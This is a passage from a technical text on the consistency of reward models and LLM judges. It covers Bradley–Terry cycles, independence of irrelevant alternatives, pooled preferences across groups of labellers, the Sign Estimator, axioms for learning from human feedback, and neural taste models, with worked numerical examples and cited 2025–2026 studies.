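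When a judge only picks winners, the Bradley–Terry model treats the log-odds of its choice as the gap between the two options' scores. Suppose a judge picks A over B 73 percent of the time and B over C 73 percent of the time. Each gap is 1, so A should lead C by 2 and win 88 percent of the time. If A beats C only 73 percent of the time, the gaps from A to B, B to C and C back to A sum to 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 instead of 0. The judge still ranks A above B and B above C, but no set of scores reproduces how often it picks each option. Another link function would not help, because any strictly increasing link requires A to beat C more often than A beats B.

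Training a reward model on inconsistent choices hides the inconsistency. If labellers pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each 65 percent of the time, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. Such a cycle can arise from pooling the choices of people who are each consistent. An auditor has to look for cycles in the choices themselves, which is impossible in most datasets because each response appears in only one comparison.

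### One dollar value per item

Developers sometimes use a language model to turn a person's description of what they want into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such numbers fit one scale. Each prompt contained a description of a user, such as someone who mainly wanted a low fare, and one of two kinds of question. For an item question, the model had to estimate the most the user would pay for a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. For a pair question, the model was shown two offers with listed prices and had to estimate how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two.

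The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. It allows each item to have any dollar value, so a poor formula for how travel time or floor area affects value cannot explain a failure.

Ford and colleagues ran two local checks. Three invented flights illustrate how they work: eight hours for $300, six hours for $320 and four hours for $340.

In the **path test**, the model estimates that the six-hour flight could cost $30 more before the user stopped preferring it to the eight-hour one, and that the four-hour flight could cost $40 more before the user stopped preferring it to the six-hour one. Together, these estimates make the four-hour flight $70 better than the eight-hour one, but the model's estimate from comparing those two directly is $50. The $20 difference is about 6 percent of the flights' average price.

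**The cross-format test.** When asked item questions, the model estimates that the user would pay at most $380 for the eight-hour flight and $450 for the four-hour flight. After subtracting the prices, the offers are worth $80 and $110, so the four-hour flight is better by $30, not $50. If the second maximum had been $410, the eight-hour flight would have been better by $10 according to the item answers, and the flight an assistant booked would have depended on which question its developer had chosen.

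The global test finds the item values that come closest to all the answers at once. In the example, the item answers are $380 and $450, but the direct pair answer implies that the values differ by $90 (the $50 plus the $40 difference in price). The closest values are $373.33 and $456.67. They miss each of the three answers by $6.67, so the best-fit error, which is the root mean squared miss, is $6.67.

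Because answers vary from call to call, even a consistent model would show some error. Ford and colleagues simulated answers with the same variability around values that fitted perfectly, and checked how often the simulated error was as large as the real one. They asked each of six models 300 questions, 240 about pairs and 60 about items, and repeated each question 15 times. The questions fell into nine groups, one for each description of a user.

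The table gives errors as percentages of average listed prices. The last three columns give the share of the 96 path comparisons that differed by more than chance, the share of the 48 cross-format comparisons that did so, and the share of cross-format comparisons in which the two formats clearly favoured opposite offers.

| Model | Groups that failed | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Path differs | Format differs | Offer reversed |
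|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

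Every model failed the joint test, which required all nine groups to be consistent. Qwen had the fewest rejections, but its error for hotels was the largest of the six and its error for apartments was larger than Claude's. Its answers probably varied more between calls, which makes a real inconsistency harder to detect. The size of the errors is therefore more useful than the number of rejections for choosing between these models.

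The hotel errors are also hard to compare with the others. The flight fit had 19 free values for 38 questions, so it could adjust to much of the disagreement, whereas the hotel fit had three for 23. The hotel questions were also extreme, with rooms from half a star to five stars at $100, $550 or $1,000 a night. At those prices, a user's budget may limit what they would pay, and the assumption that value is worth minus price fails.

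Breaking a change into smaller steps made the path test harder to pass. For four gradual changes, such as a shorter flight, Ford and colleagues compared the direct answer for the whole change with the sum of the answers for 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. GPT-OSS's average error grew from 8.3 percent of the price with two steps to 36.2 percent with 16. One possible cause is rounding, since an extra $5 on each of 16 steps adds up to $80.

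The results from Ford and colleagues show that a developer can't mix item answers and pair answers as if both came from one set of values. People also give inconsistent prices when the question changes, and the study did not put its questions to people, so the results don't show whether language models are worse than the users they stand in for.

A similar check works for judges of text that can both grade a response and compare two. *TrustJudge* (2025) defines a conflict ratio, the share of pairs in which the grades and the direct verdict disagree. For example, a pair counts as a conflict if both responses get a 4 out of 5 but the judge prefers one of them. This rule is harsh, because rounding two slightly different values to the same whole grade would also produce this result.

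### Do the rankings hold, even if the amounts do not?

Transitivity is a weaker requirement than adding up because it rules out cycles but doesn't constrain the size of the gaps. Three responses allow eight combinations of pairwise verdicts, two of which are cycles, so a judge that flipped a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5. The study left out triples in which one answer had already won two comparisons, because the third comparison could not complete a cycle. Coin flips would produce cycles in at least a third of the remaining triples, so all three judges did far better than chance.

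Many apparent cycles may come from position bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the triples in which a judge picked the same winner of every pair in both presentation orders. At most 1.7 percent of those contained a cycle. But this filter also removes the closest comparisons, and *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites evidence that cycles are most common when the options are close in quality.

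Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested transitivity on harder material. They showed five language models pairs of short stories, each describing a violation of one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty or fairness, and asked which violation was worse. They read the choice probabilities from the first token of the answer. Each model faced six sets of stories, from more to less severe, in two presentation orders, which made 60 sets of choices in all. Wasson and colleagues applied three standards:

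- Under the weak standard, one ranking exists such that the model picks the worse-ranked violation at least half the time in every pair. 36 of the 60 sets passed.
- The strict standard raises the half to nine tenths. Eight sets passed.
- The mixture standard allows the model to switch between several rankings, each of them transitive. 13 sets passed.

A model that uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time, so its pooled choices form a cycle even though each ranking is consistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this as an explanation for cycles in language models. But the cycles a mixture of rankings can produce are limited, because any single ranking satisfies at most two of these three preferences, so their probabilities can sum to at most 2. This limit can also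 exclude choices that have a clear ranking. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 60 percent, passes the weak standard and fails the mixture standard, because it picks C over A 40 percent of the time and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 is 2.2.

The weak standard is hard to meet with seven principles, so a pass rate of 36 out of 60 is better than it sounds. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and random verdicts would give a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. A single close call in the wrong direction is enough to fail a set. The models clearly have some ordering, even if it is often a weak one.

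The effect of presentation order is more damaging. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and story set, reversing the order changed the ranking or which cycles appeared. In one story set, Grok ranked physical harm the worst of the seven violations in the original order and the second least bad in the reversed order.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the weak and the mixture standards, with nearly identical rankings that put physical harm first and disloyalty last. Gemini passed the mixture standard on its average despite failing it on all 12 sets. An auditor who averages over prompts before testing for transitivity may therefore find a consistency that the individual sets lack.

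All five models answered without reasoning first, which may have made their judgments less consistent. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that language models satisfied four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, more often when they reasoned before answering.

### When a third option appears

Every logit model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the odds of choosing A over B are exp(V(A)) / exp(V(B)), regardless of which other options are available.

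IIA fails badly when two options are near copies. The commuter from the first section drives with probability 0.62 and takes the bus with probability 0.38. Suppose the bus company paints half its buses blue and an analyst lists red and blue buses as separate options. The logit now gives the car 0.45 and each colour of bus 0.27, which means it predicts that about a quarter of drivers would switch to the bus because of the paint. In reality the car would stay at 0.62 and each colour of bus would get 0.19. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) traces this red bus/blue bus problem to the economist Gerard Debreu, who described it in 1960. The logit goes wrong because it assumes the noise for each option is independent, but someone who dislikes red buses for an unobserved reason, such as crowding, will dislike blue ones too.

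Jerry Hausman and Daniel McFadden published a test of IIA in 1984. The analyst fits a logit to all the choices, then drops one option along with everyone who chose it, and fits the logit again. If IIA holds, both fits estimate the same weights, though the second is less precise because it uses fewer data. For a single weight, the test statistic is

(second weight − first weight)² / (second standard error² − first standard error²)

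Suppose the weight on cost is −0.10 with a standard error of 0.010 in the full data, and −0.13 with a standard error of 0.018 after the analyst drops the bus. The statistic is 0.0009 / 0.000224, or 4.0. That is above 3.84, so the analyst rejects IIA at the 5 percent level. A missing attribute can also cause a rejection, and in small samples the denominator is sometimes negative, which makes the test useless. The test also doesn't work on pairwise comparisons, because dropping one of two responses leaves only one.

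If a model sees the whole menu, an auditor can add an option and measure the odds again. Buchanan and Foster did so with investment portfolios. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a larger test on Jev, a commercial model that takes a text and a list of labels and returns a probability for each label. Adding one label typically changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, after allowing for variation between identical calls. Even adding an irrelevant news topic that received almost no probability changed the odds.

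Another test added a paraphrase of the rival label. The correct label's probability barely moved, from 0.656 to 0.640, whereas IIA predicts a fall to about 0.49. Another model, Kev-4B, scores each label separately, as a reward model does. Adding a label hardly changed its odds between the existing labels, but the paraphrase took probability from the correct label, as the blue bus does from the car. Passing an IIA test is therefore not a good sign when the options include near copies. The tasks were classifying bank queries and news stories, so the results do not show how much a judge of text quality would shift.

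### How three good answers can lose to a worse one

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that assuming IIA can also corrupt the training of a reward model. Suppose 70 percent of labellers like detailed answers and 30 percent like short ones. Each labeller sees three detailed answers that barely differ, plus one short answer, and picks a favourite. The 70 percent is split evenly among the detailed answers, so each gets 23.3 percent, while the short answer gets 30 percent. A logit fitted to these shares scores the short answer higher than each detailed one by ln(0.300 / 0.233) = 0.25 points. If labellers had instead compared one detailed answer with one short one, the detailed answer would have scored higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 points.

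When the menu contains k near copies of the good answer, that answer needs the support of more than k / (k + 1) of the labellers to win. With three copies the threshold is 75 percent, so the good answer loses even if 70 percent of the labellers support it.

Xu and colleagues reproduced this with real text. GPT-3.5 tended to answer the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" briefly, while GPT-4 tended to give more informative answers. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers and was instructed to prefer a concise answer 30 percent of the time and an informative one 70 percent of the time. A reward model trained on pairs picked the labeller's choice in about 70 percent of test pairs, the best possible accuracy. A model trained on menus of three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer picked the labeller's choice less than half the time and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The experiment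 used only one prompt and simulated labellers, but the arithmetic does not depend on either.

Most developers train on pairs and so avoid the problem. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers who use longer menus could convert each choice into several pairwise ones, but the result depends on the method of conversion. The obvious method records that the chosen answer beat each of the others. Per 100 menus, the short answer then wins 30 × 3 = 90 comparisons against detailed answers and loses 70, so it still leads by ln(90 / 70) = 0.25, as before. Asking labellers to rank all four answers fixes this. Labellers who like detail then put all three detailed answers above the short one, so the detailed answers win 210 comparisons to 90 and lead by the correct 0.85.

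Some training methods can go wrong even when people compare only two responses at a time. Inclusive learning scores each response by the log-probability that a language model gives it. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer the first of two ideas, and there are ten ways to phrase the first and 100 ways to phrase the second. To match people's choices, each phrasing of the first idea must be 1.5 times as likely as each phrasing of the second. The language model then expresses the first idea only 15 / 115, or 13 percent, of the time. Long ideas have more possible phrasings than short ones, so Xu and colleagues expect this method to favour length.

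### The voting condition with the same name

Researchers who study voting use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for a different condition. It requires a group's choice between A and B to depend only on how each member ranks A against B, and not on what they think of C.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, use an example with five voters to show that standard reward-model training violates it. Three voters rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Blue beats red by three votes to two, but across all pairwise comparisons, red wins seven votes, blue six and green two. When every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the options by their total wins, so red gets the highest score. The fitted model gives red a 58 percent chance of beating blue, although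 only 40 percent of voters prefer red.

This reward model satisfies IIA in the logit sense, since its odds between red and blue are the same on every menu, but it violates the voting condition because the voters' opinions of green affected the scores of red and blue. Removing green from the training comparisons would put blue ahead of red.

### What pairs can reveal about correlated preferences

Adding-up tests can show that the logit's assumption of independent noise is wrong, even in pairwise data. Suppose people split evenly between two quite different answers, A and B, and a third answer is a copy of A with one typo. People pick A over the copy 95 percent of the time because the typo is the only difference, but they still split about evenly between the copy and B. The log-odds of A over the copy, the copy over B, and B over A are 2.9, 0 and 0. These don't sum to zero, even though every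 labeller may have a consistent ranking. With equal numbers of comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit would overrate A because of the typo in the copy, giving it a 66 percent chance of beating B.

Pairwise choices, however, cannot show which utilities move together. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues study a probit model in which the noise can be correlated across options, and they prove that infinitely many patterns of correlation produce the same pairwise probabilities. Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet. Suppose people split evenly between "dog" and "cat", between "dog" and "feline", and between "cat" and "feline". The three could be unrelated options, or "cat" and "feline" could be the same option under two names. A choice among all three would distinguish these cases, because each option would get a third of the choices if they were unrelated, but "dog" would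 get half and the others a quarter each if "cat" and "feline" were the same.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With three options, the correlated probit has four unknowns, two for the average utilities and two for the noise, but pairwise data supply only three probabilities. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices among three options at a time are enough to determine the whole model, however many options there are.

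In simulations, each model received a person's ranking of four options and predicted the person's choice between two others. When options had the same average utility but strongly correlated noise, a probit trained on three-way choices was right 79 percent of the time. A logit and a probit trained on pairs were each right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the three-way probit rarely beat the logit by more than a percentage point or two, because average popularity explained most of the choices.

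The correlations mattered more for choosing a set of options. Under the logit, the best two-item sushi menu was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which the same people tend to like. Under the three-way probit, it was sea urchin and tuna, and more people found their favourite on that menu. A developer who wants a language model to offer users several drafts faces the same problem, and would need to collect choices among three or more responses and fit a model that allows correlation. Fitting the usual logit to those choices would bring back the error in which three good answers lose to a worse one.

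## Whose tradeoff a pooled reward model reports

A reward model trained on many people's comparisons has one exchange rate between two attributes of a given response. If those people disagree, the rate may not describe any of them, and it can depend on which pairs they compared.

### One rate from two groups

Suppose half the labellers give quality a weight of 4 and brevity a weight of 1, while the other half give both a weight of 1. A unit of quality is worth four units of brevity to the first group and one unit to the second. Each labeller's choices follow a logit model exactly.

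An auditor who has only the pooled choices could look at pairs that differ only in quality and pairs that differ only in brevity. When the responses differ by one unit of quality, the quality-focused group picks the better one 98.2 percent of the time and the other group 73.1 percent. The average is 85.7 percent, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.79. When the responses differ by one unit of brevity, both groups pick the briefer one 73.1 percent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Dividing the first log-odds by the second gives an apparent pooled rate of 1.79.

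| Size of each difference | Better response wins | Briefer response wins | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 units | 56.2% | 52.5% | 2.49 |
| 1 unit | 85.7% | 73.1% | 1.79 |
| 3 units | 97.6% | 95.3% | 1.24 |

When the drafts differ only slightly, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so averaging the probabilities amounts to averaging the weights, which gives 2.5. When they differ a lot, the quality-focused group's choice probability is already close to 100 percent, so a stronger preference would barely change the average. The same people would therefore produce different reward models depending on whether they compared similar drafts or very different ones.

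No single score fits these pooled choices. Suppose A has one more unit of quality than B, and C is 1.79 units briefer than B. In the pooled choices, A and C each lead B by 1.79 in log-odds, so a single score would make them tie, but 61 percent of labellers choose A over C. The pooled choices therefore violate the cycle-sum condition, even though each labeller's own choices satisfy it.

The pooled rate also depends on how consistently people choose. If the second group chose more consistently and its weights doubled to 2 and 2, its own rate would still be 1, but the pooled rate for tiny differences would fall from 2.5 to (4 + 2) / (1 + 2) = 2. For such reasons, Rawat warns against treating a pooled score as a neutral "human preference". The pooled score also reflects the sampling scheme and the loss function.

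### Letting the weights differ between people

Economists often use a mixed logit or a latent-class logit when tastes differ. A mixed logit treats each person's weights as draws from a distribution, often a normal one, and estimates its mean and spread. A latent-class logit assumes a small number of groups and estimates each group's weights and its share of the population. With q and b as A's lead in quality and brevity, the latent-class model for the example is

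P(A chosen) = 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(4q + b))) + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−(q + b)))

This is exactly right here. A mixed logit with normally distributed weights would put most people near a quality weight of 2.5, which nobody has. A mixed logit is more natural when tastes vary gradually. *MixDPO* (2026) cites a proof by McFadden and Train that mixed logits can approximate any random utility model under mild conditions, but the result requires that the distribution can be chosen freely.

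In travel data, extra classes can improve the fit a lot. In *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025), going from two classes to three raised the log-likelihood of a route choice model from −914 to −848. A plain logit is enough when there is only one chooser, which is why Reusens and colleagues used a separate logit for each language model in their hotel study.

Some methods for training on human feedback resemble these models. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, with shares that depend on the prompt, so different groups can have different exchange rates. *MixDPO* varies only a multiplier on the whole preference, so some choices can be more decisive than others, but every exchange rate stays the same. The reliability model that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes has the same limitation, because it gives each labeller a single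 number for how closely their choices follow a shared reward.

A developer generally needs several choices from each person to separate the groups. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that one comparison per labeller cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split between strong opposing views. In the example, labellers as a whole split evenly when one response is better by one unit of quality and the other is briefer by 2.5 units, but the quality-focused group picks the better response 82 percent of the time and the other group picks it 18 percent of the time. A labeller who judges two such pairs will therefore favour the same attribute both times with probability 0.70, compared with 0.50 if everyone were indifferent. A developer can detect this difference only if the dataset records who made each choice.

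### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, try to recover the population's average utility without modelling groups or tracking individuals. They first show that if utility is a weighted sum of features, and the feature differences between paired responses are normally distributed, standard reward-model training recovers weights proportional to a weighted average of people's own weights. Each person's influence is the average of p(1 − p) over the pairs, where p is that person's probability of choosing the first response, so decisive people count for less. If quality and brevity differences are independent with a standard deviation of one, the quality-focused group has about half the influence of the other group, and the pooled rate is 1.99 instead of 2.5.

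The alternative, the Sign Estimator, assumes that for any two responses, people's utility gaps are spread symmetrically around the average gap, so people choose the response with the higher average utility more than half the time. It fits a score that ranks the chosen response higher in as many of the observed comparisons as possible, regardless of the size of each score gap. With enough variation in the comparisons, it recovers the direction of the average weight vector. This direction determines every exchange rate between the average weights, but not their scale.

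A mixed logit with normally distributed weights satisfies the assumption, and so do two groups of equal size. In the example, labellers split evenly at 2.5 units of brevity per unit of quality, whether the differences between responses are large or small. If only 30 percent of labellers belonged to the quality-focused group, the average weights would give a rate of 1.9, but labellers would split evenly at 1.73 when the responses differ by one unit of quality and at 1.31 when they differ by three.

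The estimator's error, measured as the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors, is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logit. Earlier methods that allowed equally general differences between people became much slower as the number of features grew. Finding the exact optimum is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues use a smooth approximation.

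They tested the method on simulated users. GPT-4o-mini imitated 200 survey participants and gave its probability of preferring each response in 43,834 pairs. The researchers fitted a 2,880-feature weight vector to each persona and treated the average of these vectors as the truth. With 200,000 simulated choices, the angular error was 63 degrees for standard training and 41 for the Sign Estimator. The Sign Estimator also reduced disagreement with the true average ranking from about 13 percent of pairs to under 8 percent. A latent-class method with two groups also beat standard training but did worse with three or five. The Sign Estimator did best even though the personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption.

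An error of 41 degrees is still large. With two attributes, it could turn a rate of 2.5 into 0.5 or reverse the sign of the weight on brevity. Much of the error may have little effect on any particular rate when there are 2,880 features, but the experiment did not measure rates.

The Sign Estimator also doesn't solve the example that Aouad and colleagues use to motivate it. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer a response by 1 unit of utility, and 30 percent oppose it by 100. The average utility is −29.3, but the response wins 51 percent of the choices, so standard training gives it the higher reward. The Sign Estimator would too, because these preferences are not symmetric. It is also unclear whether the minority cares a hundred times as much, since it may only choose more consistently.

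### What a richer representation exposes

A reward model turns each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and computes the score from that list, so it must give two responses with the same representation the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how this constraint affects a model trained on the preferences of people who disagree in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*.

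They compare a model's training loss with the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the pooled choice probability for every pair. The excess splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, logistic function of the score gap)

Here p is the pooled probability for a pair, and p̃ is the average of p over all pairs that have the same representation. The KL divergence measures how far one probability is from another and is zero when they are equal. The first part is the information that the representation discards. With the best possible scores, the second part is the disagreement that no single score can express.

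Their example has three responses described by two yes-or-no features, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Pooled choices favour A over B, B over C, and C over A, each by two to one. If the representation includes only the first feature, A and C are identical. Averaging over them makes every p̃ equal to one half, which a constant score fits perfectly, so all the excess loss comes from discarded information. Including both features discards nothing, but the log-odds around the loop then sum to 2.08 instead of zero, and all the excess loss comes from disagreement.

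A richer representation can therefore expose inconsistency that a coarser one averages out, but it does not necessarily fit worse. In the example, both representations have an excess loss of 0.057 per comparison of different responses. More generally, adding detail cannot raise the lowest achievable loss on the full set of choice probabilities, because any score possible under the coarser representation is also possible under the richer one.

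Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic choices, ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and human judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the representation grew, the loss from discarded information fell and the loss from disagreement rose, and the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. In the synthetic data, each larger representation kept all the distinctions of the smaller ones, so something besides the tradeoff, such as imperfect fitting, must have contributed to that result.

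An auditor should therefore be careful when comparing reward models of different sizes. A small model's choices may appear to fit a single score better only because the model cannot distinguish the responses that people disagree about.

### Scoring a response lower although everyone prefers it

If every response can have its own score and labellers compare every pair equally often, Bradley–Terry training never reverses a unanimous preference. The guarantee can fail when shared weights determine all the scores. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves this for the Bradley–Terry loss and many others when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features.

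Their construction starts with three responses, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), which two groups of labellers rank in opposite orders. The best fit puts all its weight on the first feature. The researchers then add a near copy of each response. The copy of the third has slightly less of the first feature and slightly more of the second, and both groups prefer it to the original. The two are so similar that this comparison barely affects the fit, which still scores the copy lower than the original. The published proof gives the wrong weight vector for one group, but Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, note that the error is easy to correct.

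*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) needs only four responses to demonstrate the problem. An invented version of the example, using length and errors, shows how it arises. Two thirds of the labellers add 1 point per hundred words and subtract 0.6 points per error. The other third subtract 1 point per hundred words and 1 point per error. A trivial slip counts as a tenth of an error. Each labeller compares all six pairs of responses and always chooses the response they score higher.

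| Response | Words | Errors | Rank for two thirds | Rank for one third | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 400 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.00 |
| X | 400 | 0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Y | 500 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Z | 800 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

The Bradley–Terry fit adds 0.15 points per hundred words and 0.28 points per error. It scores X above W, although every labeller prefers W and dislikes errors.

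The reason is that Y beats W two to one and Z beats Y by the same margin, but Y is only 100 words longer than W, while Z is 300 words longer than Y. Length alone cannot explain both results, so the fit raises Y's score for its error. The unanimous comparison between W and X could correct this, but it has little influence because W and X differ by only a tenth of an error.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the problem can also occur with more flexible models, namely polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and bounded weights. Their construction needs more responses as the model becomes more flexible, with four for a linear reward and eight for a quadratic one. They conjecture that the result extends to transformers of fixed size. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how often real reward models reverse unanimous preferences.

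Hollender and Kraiczy also show that a fitted linear reward respects every unanimous preference, including those about pairs absent from the training data, if the differences between paired responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length in feature space. Even then, the reward can overrule a majority. Equal coverage of directions is not enough if the lengths vary. A developer with fixed features can rescale every difference to the same length, which would fix the example in the table, but balancing the directions may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones.

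Sometimes no linear reward can respect every unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a 200-word answer to both a 100-word answer and a 300-word one, a linear reward based on length alone would have to both rise and fall with length. Nasipuri and colleagues give the general condition in terms of the winner's features minus the loser's for each preference the reward must respect. A suitable linear reward exists unless some combination of these differences, with non-negative weights that are not all zero, adds up to zero.

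When none exists, their method adds a separate correction to each response's score, keeping the corrections small while penalising mistakes in the linear part. Only the linear part can score new responses, so they tested it alone on 500 questions, each with four statements that five people had ranked. It reversed 0.44 percent of unanimous preferences, compared with 2.24 percent for a linear Bradley–Terry model. But they counted these reversals on the same rankings they had used for fitting, so the advantage might be smaller on new statements.

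### What people say they want and what they reward

A developer might try to avoid these problems by asking people directly how much they value each attribute. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compares such answers with people's ratings of responses in PRISM, one of the datasets in Verhoeven and colleagues' regression. The 1,396 participants first rated the importance of attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity, then rated 29,347 responses on a scale from 1 to 100.

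Length was the feature most strongly associated with ratings, although the survey had not asked about it. Among responses to the same prompt, those one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, after adjusting for the other measured features and for which model wrote the response. The same increase in relevance to the prompt went with 3.69 more points, and in lists and headings with 1.93 more. Refusal language went with 2.14 fewer points. These associations may not be causal, and part of the one for length may reflect useful detail, since participants also saw longer responses as more factual.

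The weights changed with context. The weight on length rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length. The weight on length was also 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, while the weight on relevance was 1.43 points lower. A change of scale alone would have moved both weights in the same direction, so the exchange rate between length and relevance changed. A single pooled rate would hide this variation even if everyone had the same tastes.

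Participants who said an attribute was important did not, on average, give significantly more weight to the text feature meant to measure it (0.09 points, standard error 0.08). But they gave higher ratings to responses from language models that other participants considered strong on that attribute. The first result does not show that people misjudge their own priorities, because most of the text features matched people's perceptions poorly. The measure of factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words.

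Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. How participants rated the survey's attributes relative to one another did not detectably predict this weight.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much people differ. On a scale that adjusts for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the weight on length had a mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.17 across people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9 percent of people favour shorter responses when the other measured features are equal. This minority can't be seen from a single positive weight estimated on pooled data.

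Estimating the weight for a particular person is much harder. The median participant had only six conversations, and weights estimated from two random halves of a person's conversations had an average correlation of just 0.02 across the features. A pooled linear model correctly ordered 65.8 percent of held-out pairs. Adding personal information improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model improved it by 1.11.

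## Building sensible tradeoffs into the model

The audits described so far test for bad tradeoffs after training. Some designs rule out certain failures beforehand by limiting how attributes can affect the score. Economists developed several of these designs to model travel choices, and AI developers now use related ideas in reward models that score accuracy, helpfulness or safety separately.

### A network that sets the weights

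An economist who thinks that richer people pay more to save time has to write this into a logit by hand. Han, Zegras and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural-embedded Choice Model*, let a neural network find such patterns. Their TasteNet reads a traveller's characteristics, such as income and work schedule, and outputs that person's weights for an ordinary utility:

V = (cost weight) × cost + (time weight) × time

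The network takes no information about the trip as input, so the model gives each person a single value of time, and the demand curve cannot turn upward at high prices as some did in Singapore. To fix the sign of a coefficient, the designer passes the network's output u through a function such as −exp(−u), which is always negative. The sign then holds even for travellers unlike any in the training data, which a gradient penalty cannot guarantee. A second option, setting wrong-signed weights to zero, left more than half of the Chicago travellers with no response to cost.

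Han and colleagues tested TasteNet on 14,000 simulated choices between two options. Each dollar lowered utility by 1. The effect of a minute of travel depended on income, full-time work and flexible hours, and on how each pair of these combined. For example, a full-time worker with fixed hours who earned $30 an hour would pay $33 to save an hour of travel. Two of the comparison logits had the wrong formula because they left out some or all of the paired effects.

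| Model | Average error in value of time | Average error in elasticity | Test choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit with no paired effects | 10.1% | 55% | 72.2% |
| Logit with one paired effect | 10.1% | 56% | 72.4% |
| Logit with the true formula | 0.5% | 3% | 78.5% |
| TasteNet | 0.3% | 2% | 78.6% |

A 10 percent error in the value of time led to a much larger error in the elasticity. The wrong logits' estimates of the value of time were off by about $1.70 an hour on average. If one option takes an hour longer than the other, an error of that size shifts the log-odds by 1.7 and the odds by a factor of 5.5. The elasticity is then wrong too, because it depends on the choice probability.

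The test suited TasteNet because the simulated people had the kind of utility that TasteNet assumes. A logit would have done equally well if an economist had thought to include all the paired effects. On real choices from the Swissmetro survey, TasteNet predicted 70.3 percent of test choices correctly, against 67.8 percent for the best of three logits. But each respondent made nine choices, and Han and colleagues split the choices at random, so nearly all the test choices came from people who were also in the training data. TasteNet's average values of time were 17 to 26 percent higher than the best logit's, and the true values are unknown.

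In a version for text, a network would read the prompt and output the weights on errors, length and so on. An error could then lower the score more in a medical answer than in a history answer, but it would always lower it. ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the double-rewrite experiments, comes close to this design. As Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, ArmoRM predicts 19 attributes of a response and uses a second network to weight them according to the prompt. An auditor can print the weights for any prompt and see how much of one attribute offsets a loss in another.

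### Adding a foundation model to a logit

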